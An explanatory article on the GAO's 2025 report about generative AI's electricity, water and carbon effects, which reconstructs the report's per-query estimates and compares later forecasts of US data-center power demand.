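# The GAO's 2025 Report on Generative AI's Energy, Water and Human Effects

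## What GAO was asked and how it worked

On 22 April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency that works for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence: Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (GAO-25-107172). The report covers the electricity and water used by generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt, as well as its carbon emissions and the harm it can do to people. GAO concluded that generative AI uses significant energy and water and that companies mostly do not report the details. It could not establish what share of the electricity used by data centers, the buildings that house large computer systems, goes to generative AI, but it cited a projection that all data centers could rise from about 4 percent of US electricity demand in 2022 to 6 percent in 2026.

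That is a modest conclusion for about a year and a half of work, partly because of the kind of study this was, but more because GAO could get only limited evidence.

### Technology assessments and audits

The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created GAO, often called the congressional watchdog. Under that act, GAO investigates how the government uses public funds, reports its findings and recommends ways to spend more economically and efficiently.

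GAO began doing technology assessments much later. Congress had a separate Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995. GAO started a pilot program in 2002 and made the function permanent in 2008. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which later led the generative AI project. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines an assessment as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects.

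Such an assessment may include policy options, which are actions that legislators, agencies, standards bodies, companies or others could take. GAO addresses them to policymakers in general and does not endorse any of them or rank them overall. The generative AI report includes policy options, one of which is to do nothing new. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, mistakenly described the options as recommendations. The difference matters because no particular agency is accountable for a policy option.

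GAO applies the same quality standards to both kinds of work, but the source material differed here. *Artificial Intelligence: Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), which GAO published three months later, was a performance audit under government auditing standards. The auditors started from inventories of AI uses that 11 federal agencies had submitted to the White House budget office. They looked for duplicate and missing entries, confirmed with the agencies which uses involved generative AI, and counted 32 such uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. For its report on generative AI's effects, GAO had no similar inventory of private companies' electricity and water use.

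### The request and the earlier reports

Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan, asked for the study. On 22 June 2023 they wrote to Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General and head of GAO, to request a detailed technology assessment of generative AI's potential harms and ways to mitigate them (Markey and Peters, 2023). They listed 13 questions. Several concerned developers' conduct, such as whether they disclose their training data and whether commercial pressure cuts into testing. Others dealt with attacks on the systems, the workers who label disturbing material, and federal agencies' use of the technology. The last question was about risks "up to human extinction".

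Only question 10 was about the environment. The senators asked about the current and future impacts of large-scale deployment, including energy consumption, grid stability and electronic waste. Elsewhere in the letter they said that data center cooling can strain local water supplies, but they left water out of the question itself. They wanted to know about the data centers needed to run AI models, but most of the estimates GAO found were about the energy needed to build the models.

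GAO accepted the request before the end of June but had not yet settled its approach or timetable, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. Work on the environmental and human effects ran from November 2023 to April 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project's entry on the website of EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices.

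By then GAO had divided its work on generative AI into a series of reports. The first, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-24-106946), appeared on 20 June 2024 and described how the technology works and what companies sell. The second, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-25-107651), appeared on 22 October 2024 and described how developers train, test and release their models. It also covered two subjects from the senators' list: poisoned training data, and prompts written to get a model past its controls. The third was the environmental study, and the fourth was the audit of federal agencies.

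For the first two reports, GAO interviewed several leading developers, chosen partly because they had made voluntary commitments to the White House on managing AI risks. The companies did not give GAO detailed information about their training datasets beyond what they had already published, and many said only that the data came from publicly available material on the internet. They were later reticent about energy and water as well.

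Markey welcomed the finished study in a statement on 28 April (Senator Markey's office, 2025), saying it "confirms what we have known to be true", namely that AI harms the climate and communities. He urged colleagues to pass a bill on measuring those harms, which he had introduced in February 2024 while GAO was still working on the study. GAO was more guarded, calling both the benefits and the risks of generative AI "unknown or unclear".

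### Where the numbers came from

GAO set out to answer three questions: how generative AI may affect the environment, how it may affect people, and what policy options exist to enhance its benefits or mitigate its effects. In response to the second question, GAO listed five risks.

To answer them, GAO's staff read the literature, including federal agency documents, and interviewed officials, people in industry and academics. They also convened a meeting of experts and attended AI conferences. This account comes from a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*, which calls the 47-page result a meta-analysis of existing data. That term is a little generous, because GAO reported separate estimates by different people rather than pooling many studies into a single figure, as a statistical meta-analysis does.

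GAO did not take any measurements itself, so each number in the report is only as reliable as its original source.

One of the most quoted figures is GAO's statement that new data centers often need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, "roughly equivalent to powering 80,000 to 800,000 households". The Congressional Research Service, which also works for Congress, has almost the same sentence in *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, updated in January 2026, and credits it to an outside report. Both agencies are probably repeating a single estimate, in which case the second appearance doesn't confirm the first.

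Some news reports also left out GAO's qualifications. MeriTalk applied the household comparison to data centers in general, although GAO was describing large new ones. GAO said cooling can take *up to* 40 percent of a data center's energy, but 404 Media reported a flat 40 percent.

Government data was little better. When the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, piloted a survey of data centers' energy use, it approached 50 facilities and got nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies keep some of the missing data secret, but other data may not exist in any usable form. GAO pointed out that as companies build generative AI into their other products, it becomes difficult to separate its energy and water use from that of other AI and ordinary software.

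### Training, inference and units of electricity

Generative AI uses electricity in two stages. Training builds a model from data. For a large model this can take tens of thousands of processors running for months, GAO reported in its first study, and may cost several hundred million dollars. Inference is running the finished model to answer queries. A developer pays the energy cost of a training run once, but the cost of inference grows for as long as people use the model. In simplified form:

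total energy = training energy + (energy per query × number of queries)

Most published estimates cover the energy used to train a model. Training may account for most of the total if few people use the model. If the model is popular, answering queries can use more energy than training did, but nobody outside the company can tell when that happens without knowing both the energy per query and the number of queries.

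Power and energy are easy to confuse. Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, in watts. A kilowatt is 1,000 watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount used over time, in watt-hours (Wh), and national totals usually come in terawatt-hours (TWh), or trillions of watt-hours. Multiplying power by time gives energy. The Congressional Research Service describes an experiment in which researchers trained a large model for eight hours on eight GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI training. The chips drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts. Eight hours at that rate comes to about 63 kilowatt-hours, and the researchers recorded 62. (The small gap is no mystery, since a median is not an average.)

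By the same calculation, a whole data center drawing 100 MW continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, or just under 0.9 TWh. Divided among 80,000 households, that is about 10,950 kilowatt-hours each. Actual annual use will normally be lower, because a facility's rated capacity is the most it can draw.

Energy estimates also depend on which electricity they count. The 62 kilowatt-hours powered only the chips, but a data center also needs electricity for cooling and other equipment. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the power used by the whole facility divided by the power used by its computing equipment. The Congressional Research Service gives a PUE of 2 as typical of very small data centers, and large ones can cool more efficiently. At a PUE of 2, the whole facility would use at least 124 kilowatt-hours for the same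 training run. Two correct estimates of that run can therefore differ by a factor of two.

### Water and carbon

Computers turn electricity into heat, and many data centers use water to remove it. Cooling towers spray water over surfaces, where it evaporates and carries heat away, so operators must keep replacing it. They also periodically flush the towers to clear the mineral scale that evaporation leaves. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) defines water consumption as water withdrawn from a source and no longer available for reuse.

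Direct use is the water a data center consumes on its own site, mostly for cooling. Indirect use is the water that power plants consume in generating its electricity. Estimates that count only direct use can be much lower than those that count both. The International Energy Agency, as cited by the Congressional Research Service, put the direct consumption of a 100 MW data center in the United States at roughly that of 2,600 households. The same facility could use as much electricity as 80,000 households, so measured in households, its demand for electricity is far larger than its demand for water. Its water use can still matter to a town that is already short of water, and the water figure is an average over several cooling methods that differ a good deal.

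Saving water at a data center may increase water consumption at a power plant elsewhere. Air-cooled chillers consume no water on site but need more electricity than evaporative systems. One vendor claims that water cooling can halve the power needed. GAO found only limited estimates of generative AI's water consumption.

Carbon emissions also depend on the electricity supply, so training the same model on the same chips can cause different emissions in different places. Researchers estimate emissions by multiplying the electricity used by the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the grid that supplied it. In a GAO example quoted by 404 Media, training a model in the northwestern United States, where hydropower generates 44 percent of the electricity, causes lower emissions than training it in the Midwest, where coal generates 38 percent.

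The example shows which region's electricity emits more carbon, but not how much more. The two percentages describe different fuels and leave out the sources of the other 56 percent of electricity in the Northwest and 62 percent in the Midwest. To estimate emissions in tons, a researcher needs to know where the training took place and the emissions rate of that region's whole electricity mix. If the developer has not disclosed the location, the researcher has to assume a grid, and assuming one twice as carbon-intensive doubles the estimate.

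This calculation also does not include the equipment. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, GAO gave the example of a server, which has already caused emissions by the time it reaches a data center, from the mining of its raw materials and the energy used to assemble and transport it. Markey and Peters had raised the same life cycle in 2023, from mining to electronic waste. GAO cited proposals for counting the emissions from building this infrastructure but noted that the data were lacking.

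## Energy, carbon and water for one model and one query

According to 404 Media, GAO put the carbon emissions from training at 8,930 metric tons for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 1,247.61 for Google's Gemma 2 and 552 for OpenAI's GPT-3. 404 Media wrote that Gemma 2 "topped the list", although the Llama figure is about seven times as high. In GAO's example, training used about a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool of water. GAO also estimated the electricity and water that 250 million queries a day would use. Some of the numbers behind these estimates were several years old.

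### Carbon from training

*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Llama and Gemma figures come from the developers. Meta published its figure in a model card, the information sheet that accompanies a released model, and Google published its figure in a technical report. Meta's 8,930 tons is for a single model, while Google's total covers the whole Gemma 2 family. Meta's total for its Llama 3.1 family was 11,390 tons. The average American emits 18 tons a year, according to a Stanford University report cited in Axios' *AI's climate impact is still a black box* (2025), so training the single Llama model emitted about as much as 500 Americans do in a year.

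The GPT-3 figure comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which put the training run at 1,287 megawatt-hours. All such estimates use roughly the same formula:

emissions = chips × hours × power per chip × facility overhead × grid carbon per kilowatt-hour

The formula is simple, but a wrong input can throw the answer off badly. *Carbontracker* (2020) contains an earlier estimate for GPT-3, which started from OpenAI's statement that training took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations:

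- At 130 trillion operations a second, the work would take one chip 2.4 billion seconds, or about 310 chips 90 days.
- At 250 watts a chip and a power usage effectiveness of 1.125, that comes to about 189 megawatt-hours.
- At the US average of 449 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the emissions are about 85 tons.

The 2021 estimate was nearly seven times higher than the 2020 one for electricity and more than six times higher for carbon. The grid explains almost none of the gap, since both papers used a US average. The estimates differ mainly because the 2020 calculation assumed every chip ran at its top rated speed, while the 2021 paper used performance and power that OpenAI had measured. GAO chose the better estimate, but its 552-ton figure still assumes an average US grid.

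Meta's emissions figure for Llama assumes that the chips drew maximum power throughout training, according to Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. The power draw that Morrison's team recorded for its own chips fluctuated between about 15 and 85 percent of the maximum. Meta may therefore have overstated the emissions of the training run, but it also left out everything before the run.

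### Experiments, failed runs and hardware

Developers test many settings and mixtures of data in smaller runs before they train the model they release. Most published figures, including GAO's three, omit this work. Morrison and colleagues could count it because several of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit laboratory that built the models they measured. These were small language models. The largest had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 405 billion.

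The team logged one server's power use several times a second during each run and scaled the result up to all the servers involved. To estimate emissions, it then applied the overhead and carbon intensity of the two data centers, in Texas and Iowa. The whole series emitted 493 tons. Of this, 159 tons came from 813 development runs and 22 from manufacturing the chips, which leaves about 312 for the final training runs. Development emitted about half as much as final training. The manufacturing figure is the weakest because Nvidia does not publish the emissions from making its chips, so the team used an older estimate.

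The series also consumed 2.769 million liters of water, almost all of it at power plants. The cooling systems were closed loops that evaporated no water, but generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity consumed 1.29 liters in Texas and 3.10 liters in Iowa.

Even this total was a lower bound, because the team measured only the servers' graphics chips. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplied chip power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server. It covered Olmo 3, a newer family with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million chip-hours, at an average of about 630 watts per chip. With the server correction, a factor of 1.2 for the building and 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the estimate comes to 647 tons of carbon dioxide.

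A conventional model card would include nothing further. Development added 2,757 tons, generating artificial training data added 675 and manufacturing added 172, bringing the carbon total to 4,251 tons. That is more than eight times the total in the 2025 study, though it would have been about five times without the new 1.74 multiplier. Water consumption was 15.9 million liters.

Development took 82 percent of the chip time, not counting the data generation. (The 2026 paper gives the share in the earlier study as about half of all computing, but by emissions it was about a third.) One reason for the growth is that modern models go through extra stages of training, each with its own settings to test. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, take especially large amounts of energy to train. The last stages of training used 17 times as much energy for the 32-billion-parameter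 reasoning model as for its ordinary counterpart.

The pattern does not seem unique to a nonprofit laboratory. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite an analysis of financial disclosures from three major AI companies, which found that final training runs made up only 10 to 23 percent of spending on computing for research and development. Those percentages can't be applied directly to GAO's tonnages, because research spending covers more than one model, but they suggest that the omitted part is often larger than the final training run.

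### How little developers disclose

GAO could list only models with a published estimate. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10 percent in 2022, then fell as companies kept more of their work secret. By the first quarter of 2025, the developers of most new models published neither environmental data nor enough technical detail for outsiders to make an estimate.

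People also tend to use models whose developers publish no environmental data. Luccioni and colleagues looked at May 2025 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and measured it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Models with no disclosure handled 84 percent of the tokens, while models with direct disclosure handled 2 percent. GAO's option of better reporting is meant to address this gap.

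### Water from training

GAO's swimming pool comparison probably comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023). *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* estimated that training GPT-3 in Microsoft's US data centers would evaporate about 700,000 liters of water on site, a little over a quarter of the 2.5 million liters in an Olympic pool.

The estimate uses the same 1,287 megawatt-hours as the carbon figure. Li and colleagues multiplied it by 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour, Microsoft's US average for cooling, to get 708,000 liters. To add the water used in generating the electricity, they multiplied the energy by 1.17 for the building's overhead and by 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour, which gives another 4.7 million liters. The total is 5.4 million liters. If this was GAO's source, its example covered only 13 percent of that total.

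Nobody outside the companies knows where OpenAI trained GPT-3, and the estimate of its water use depends heavily on the location. The same method gives a total of 2.4 million liters for Texas and 15.3 million for Washington state, where power generation consumes far more water per kilowatt-hour. Hydropower lowers the carbon figure, but this method counts the water that evaporates from reservoirs. Morrison and colleagues objected in 2025 that the GPT-3 water estimates rest on speculation about location and energy use. The estimates are still cited because no better ones are available. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) repeats the 700,000-liter figure, and also cites a finding that less than a third of data center operators measure how efficiently they use water.

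### Working back from GAO's query totals

According to 404 Media, GAO estimated that 250 million queries a day would use 1,100,836 gallons of water and as much electricity as 26,071 US households. Totals this exact usually come from multiplying round numbers, which are easy to work out in this case.

Suppose that a household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Then 26,071 households use 750,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which is 3 watt-hours for each of the 250 million queries. Running the sum forwards from 3 watt-hours gives 26,071.4 households. The water total comes to 16.7 milliliters a query, or 500 milliliters for every 30 queries, and running that forwards gives GAO's number to within a gallon. The inputs are still an inference, but coincidence is unlikely. (With a household average of 10,950 kilowatt-hours, which GAO's comparison for large data centers implies, the answer would be 3.1 watt-hours.)

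The estimate that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours appears to come from a remark by someone with no connection to OpenAI. GAO cited an estimate that generative AI "could cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". Luccioni and colleagues trace the comparison to John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who said almost the same thing to Reuters in 2023. He was probably talking about money, since the article's headline referred to a "billion-dollar search problem". Later that year the researcher Alex de Vries published an estimate of about 3 watt-hours per exchange with a language model. By Luccioni's account, he multiplied Hennessy's ten by 0.3 watt-hours, Google's figure for a search in a 2009 blog post.

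Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, describe de Vries's method differently, as a calculation from chip specifications and an assumed model size. On either account, he had not measured ChatGPT's consumption. Even so, 53 of the 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues checked gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the tenfold comparison.

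The water input almost certainly comes from Li and colleagues, who wrote that GPT-3 consumes a 500-milliliter bottle of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses. Thirty is the middle of that range, and their US average is 29.6 responses per bottle. They assumed 4 watt-hours of server energy per response, based on a rough figure OpenAI published for generating a page of text. On-site cooling then takes 2.2 milliliters of water per response, and power generation takes 14.7.

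GAO's two totals therefore seem to be based on different amounts of energy for the same query. At 3 watt-hours per query instead of 4, Li's method would give about 840,000 gallons a day. The pool figure also appears to leave out water used at power plants, which the query total includes.

### Newer figures for a single query

In June 2025, two months after GAO's report, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.3 milliliters) of water. That is about a ninth of the electricity and a fiftieth of the water in GAO's estimate. He did not explain what the figures covered or what he meant by an average query. The research group Epoch AI had independently estimated 0.3 watt-hours, which lends some support to the electricity figure. The water figure works out to just under 1 liter per kilowatt-hour. Power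 generation alone consumes about three times that in the United States, so Altman probably counted only the water used to cool data centers.

In a much more detailed account, Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured the electricity used by the machines running its Gemini assistant in May 2025 and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for the processors and memory beside them, and 0.02 each for idle backup machines and building overhead. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centers would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

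Google put water consumption at 0.26 milliliters, again for cooling alone. Adding the water used to generate electricity, at Li's US average, would bring it to about 1 milliliter. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute some of the wide spread in published estimates to whether they include this off-site water. It does explain part of the gap between Li's 16.9 milliliters and Google's 0.26, but Li's figure would still be 2.2 without it. Most of the remaining difference comes from the energy assumed for each query.

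Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams is lowered to account for the clean energy the company buys. It would be about three times higher if it were based on the average emissions of the grids Google uses. The study also excludes training, external networks and users' devices, and it covers only text.

Google's figure is also a median. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and used the average of the model that served the middle prompt. Energy-intensive prompts sent to larger models therefore barely affect the result. Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over the preceding year, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. If so, GAO's figure of 3 watt-hours would have been too low for Gemini a year before the report came out. Some of the fall may reflect a switch of ordinary prompts to a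 smaller model, which would change the model that supplies the median.

Independent tests give very different figures for the energy used per prompt. Two benchmarks of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, gave roughly 0.3 and 1.7 watt-hours, a sixfold difference. One reason is batching, or processing many users' prompts together to keep the chips busy. The AI Energy Score benchmark runs one prompt at a time so that models are easy to compare, which probably overstates the energy a prompt uses in a commercial service. Li and colleagues cite about 10 watt-hours per request for a similar Llama model under strict response-time targets.

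Long tasks are harder to capture in a single figure. Morrison, Smith and Strubell found that practice answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during the training of Olmo 3's reasoning models. The French company Mistral based its estimate of 45 milliliters of water on a 400-token reply. If energy use rises roughly in line with length, the longer answer needs about 25 times as much energy. The practice answers were not replies to everyday questions from users, but an AI agent may call a model many times to finish one job, and a figure for the median chat prompt is a poor guide to what such a job uses.

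### The daily total with newer numbers

By mid-2025 ChatGPT was handling 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to TechSpot, ten times the volume in GAO's example. In April 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported a higher estimate from BestBrokers, a website that compares brokers. BestBrokers assumed 25 prompts per user per week, or 3.2 billion a day in total, and 18.9 watt-hours per prompt. The table converts each total into a number of households, assuming each household uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

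| Inputs | Queries a day | Wh per query | MWh a day | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (inferred) | 250 million | 3 | 750 | 26,071 |
| TechSpot's volume, Altman's energy figure | 2.5 billion | 0.34 | 850 | about 29,500 |
| BestBrokers' volume, Altman's energy figure | 3.2 billion | 0.34 | 1,088 | about 37,800 |
| BestBrokers' volume and energy figure | 3.2 billion | 18.9 | 60,480 | about 2.1 million |

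With the 2025 numbers, each query uses about a ninth of the electricity but there are ten times as many queries, so the total is 13 percent higher than GAO's. The last row shows how much the total depends on energy per query. BestBrokers' 18.9 watt-hours is the least reliable input in the table, though a service that answered mostly with long reasoning could plausibly use far more than 0.34 watt-hours per query. Google's 0.24 watt-hours can't be used here because it is a median, and calculating a total requires an average, which accounts for the queries that use the most energy.

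Estimates of water use depend on whether they include the water used to generate electricity. At Altman's rate, 2.5 billion prompts would consume about 212,500 gallons a day, about a fifth of GAO's total of 1.1 million. Adding power generation at Li's US average raises that to roughly 920,000 gallons. The academic paper *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) projected that OpenAI's GPT-4o alone would evaporate at least 1.33 billion liters in 2025, or nearly a million gallons a day.

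At these volumes, the electricity used to train a model also looks small compared with what its users consume. At 850 megawatt-hours a day, ChatGPT would use as much electricity in about a day and a half as it took to train GPT-3. Training Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 Meta model, took 3,500 megawatt-hours, equal to about four days of ChatGPT use at that rate.

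## National data-center demand: the projection and later figures

Multiplying energy per query by the number of queries gives the energy use of one chatbot at best. For a national figure, GAO relied on the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. The IEA projected that data centers could go from about 4 percent of US electricity demand in 2022 to 6 percent in 2026. Two later estimates for 2026 are close to 6 percent, and a third is about 7 percent. But the IEA's 2022 figure was probably too high, which would mean that demand has grown faster than the IEA expected.

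### The IEA projection

The projection comes from the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reproduces the passage, which puts US data-center demand at around 200 TWh in 2022 and almost 260 TWh in 2026. S&P Global (2024) reported the same numbers. The IEA attributed the US growth to 5G networks, cloud services and state tax incentives, and discussed AI separately as another source of demand. Fifteen months later, GAO expected generative AI to be a driving force behind demand.

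The IEA's two figures for 2022 don't quite match. US demand hit a record 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to government figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*, so 200 TWh in 2022 was at least 4.8 percent of demand. The IEA later lowered its estimate. In a 2025 text reprinted by REGlobal, it estimated that US data centers used about 180 TWh in 2024, less than its earlier figure for 2022.

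GAO's summary cites only the IEA, though a newer forecast came out four months before GAO's report. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) at the Department of Energy-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that data centers used 176 TWh in 2023. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity. At a steady growth rate, that range implies about 254 to 360 TWh in 2026, so the IEA's figure of 260 TWh is near the low end.

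### Estimates for 2026

Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) note in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report, that comprehensive statistics on data centers' consumption are not available. The IEA's projection can therefore be compared only with other estimates.

The energy research firm BloombergNEF put data centers' share of US power at 5.9 percent in July 2026, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). The International Data Center Authority, an industry organization, gives 6 percent, based on an average draw of 29.2 GW, or about 256 TWh a year. Both figures are very close to the projection.

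Berkeley Lab's newer estimate is higher. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the US total. Under their main scenario, consumption grows 22 percent in 2025 and 29 percent in 2026, to about 234 and 302 TWh. The government expects total US demand of 4,248 TWh in 2026, so data centers would account for about 7.1 percent.

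Berkeley Lab's figures imply that US data-center demand grows by 42 TWh in 2025, which is plausible. IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* puts growth in total US demand at 2 percent that year and attributes around half of it to data centers, or about 41 TWh. The agreement is only modest support, because the two organizations use similar methods.

GAO's 6 percent therefore looks about right or somewhat low. The IEA had expected data-center demand to grow 30 percent over four years. Demand would have to grow 42 percent in two years to rise from the IEA's revised 180 TWh in 2024 to 256 TWh in 2026.

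The IEA's global projection has been less accurate. Its main scenario projected that data centers and cryptocurrency would use just over 800 TWh in 2026, or about 640 TWh without cryptocurrency. In *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers rival most countries*, Borenstein (2026) cites a United Nations University report that put data centers at 448 TWh in 2025. Gröger, in *Between Energy Transition and US-Rollback*, estimated at least 485 TWh, more than half of it in the United States. Even from 485 TWh, consumption would have to grow by nearly a third in one year to reach 640 TWh.

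### What different totals include

S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts grid power for US data centers at 64.4 GW in 2025, including cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out. Drawing that much power continuously for a year would use 564 TWh, more than twice Berkeley Lab's total for 2025. Cryptocurrency is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The S&P figure is probably closer to these facilities' maximum draw than to their average.

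Small server rooms affect the total less. *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power-industry research organization, estimates that small sites hold roughly half of all servers but use only about 10 percent of data centers' electricity. Leaving them out would reduce a 6 percent share to 5.4 percent.

A Harvard-led study published in November 2026 arrived at just 82 TWh, or about 2 percent of US electricity. According to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), the researchers catalogued 403 hyperscale facilities, the warehouse-sized sites that serve large cloud and AI companies, and converted each one's power capacity into likely electricity use. The total excludes smaller data centers and any hyperscale site that the team could not verify. In Virginia, the 142 sites it included used the equivalent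 of 15.5 percent of the state's electricity sales, but the state's largest utility, Dominion Energy, estimated that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. (Dominion doesn't serve the whole state, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.)

The same team's earlier study, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), shows how much estimates depend on which data centers are included. It covered 2,132 data centers of all kinds and found that they used more than 4 percent of US electricity.

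### Berkeley Lab's bottom-up model

Smith and colleagues built their estimate by counting equipment and multiplying by the electricity each device uses. The model has four steps:

1. **Count the servers.** Each year's stock is the previous year's, plus new shipments, minus retirements. Market research firms supply the shipment data. The team assumes that AI servers last five years.
2. **Estimate each server's average power.** This is its working power times the share of time it works, plus its idle power times the rest.
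3. **Add up the computing equipment.** The team multiplies the number of devices of each type by their average power and by 8,760 hours, and includes storage and networking equipment.
4. **Add the building.** Multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

Small assumptions matter most in the second step. The team assumes that servers answering queries will be busy only 20 percent of the time in 2030, because operators need enough of them for peak hours, and that idle AI servers draw 20 percent of their rated power. Under these assumptions, a hypothetical server rated at 10 kilowatts that draws 8 when busy and 2 when idle would average 3.2 kilowatts and use half of its electricity while idle. If the busy share and the idle power both rose to 30 percent, the average would be 4.5 kilowatts, or 41 percent more.

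Nobody outside the operators knows which assumption about idle power is more accurate. The 20 percent figure comes from laboratory measurements, and a hardware architect at a chip manufacturer confirmed it. Other industry experts thought idle power could reach 50 percent in commercial data centers, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly.

In the main scenario, which the team calls the reference case, data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity. Four other cases each change one part of the model, one more combines the lowest values, and another combines the highest.

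| Case | 2030 total (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| AI servers last four years | 590 | 10.7% |
| Higher idle power and use when answering queries | 782 | 14.2% |
| All low values | 521 | 9.5% |
| All high values | 843 | 15.3% |

The full range is deliberately wide, since it is unlikely that every assumption is wrong in the same direction. It still excludes shortages of grid power and sudden changes in the market, which the team did not model, so the team in effect assumed that operators can plug in every server they buy. The team also assigned the world's entire supply of custom AI chips to the United States, because no data show how many go elsewhere.

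### Other forecasts

EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity in 2030, a range 60 percent higher than its earlier scenarios. Lawson and colleagues convert that to roughly 380 to 790 TWh. EPRI's highest percentage is above Berkeley Lab's 15.3 percent, but its highest total is below Berkeley Lab's 843 TWh, because EPRI's percentages imply total US consumption of no more than about 4,650 TWh in 2030, compared with about 5,500 TWh for Berkeley Lab's. If the rest of the economy uses less electricity than Berkeley Lab assumed, data centers will account for a larger share even if they use no more themselves.

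BloombergNEF has raised its forecast twice. In April 2025 it expected US data center demand to reach 78 GW in 2035. It raised that to 106 GW in December, which Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) called still conservative compared with estimates from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. By July 2026 the forecast was 194 GW. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gives 118 GW for 2030 and attributes the increase mainly to another 101 GW of announced projects. Capacity doesn't convert directly into annual consumption, but 118 GW would match Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh if the facilities ran at an average of 63 percent of capacity.

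Government forecasts differ just as much. The Energy Information Administration expects servers to use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026). Berkeley Lab's reference case implies about 425 TWh for servers alone in 2030, which is already close to the low end of that 2050 range.

There is good reason to suspect that some forecasts are too high. Developers often apply to several utilities for the same project, and *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that these duplicate requests, along with speculative ones, inflate figures taken from grid-connection queues. London Economics, in a study for an environmental advocacy group, found a bias toward overestimating how many data centers developers will build. BloombergNEF's forecast is more exposed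 to this problem than Berkeley Lab's because it depends heavily on announced projects.

Delays in opening data centers can also change the demand figure for a particular year considerably, although a late data center still uses electricity once it opens. Goldman Sachs drew attention to delays in May 2026, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, has lowered its summer demand forecasts. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes slow grid connections as a constraint. Berkeley Lab's reference case grows about 21 percent a year, so if all of that growth came a year late, the 2030 total would be about 536 TWh instead of 649.

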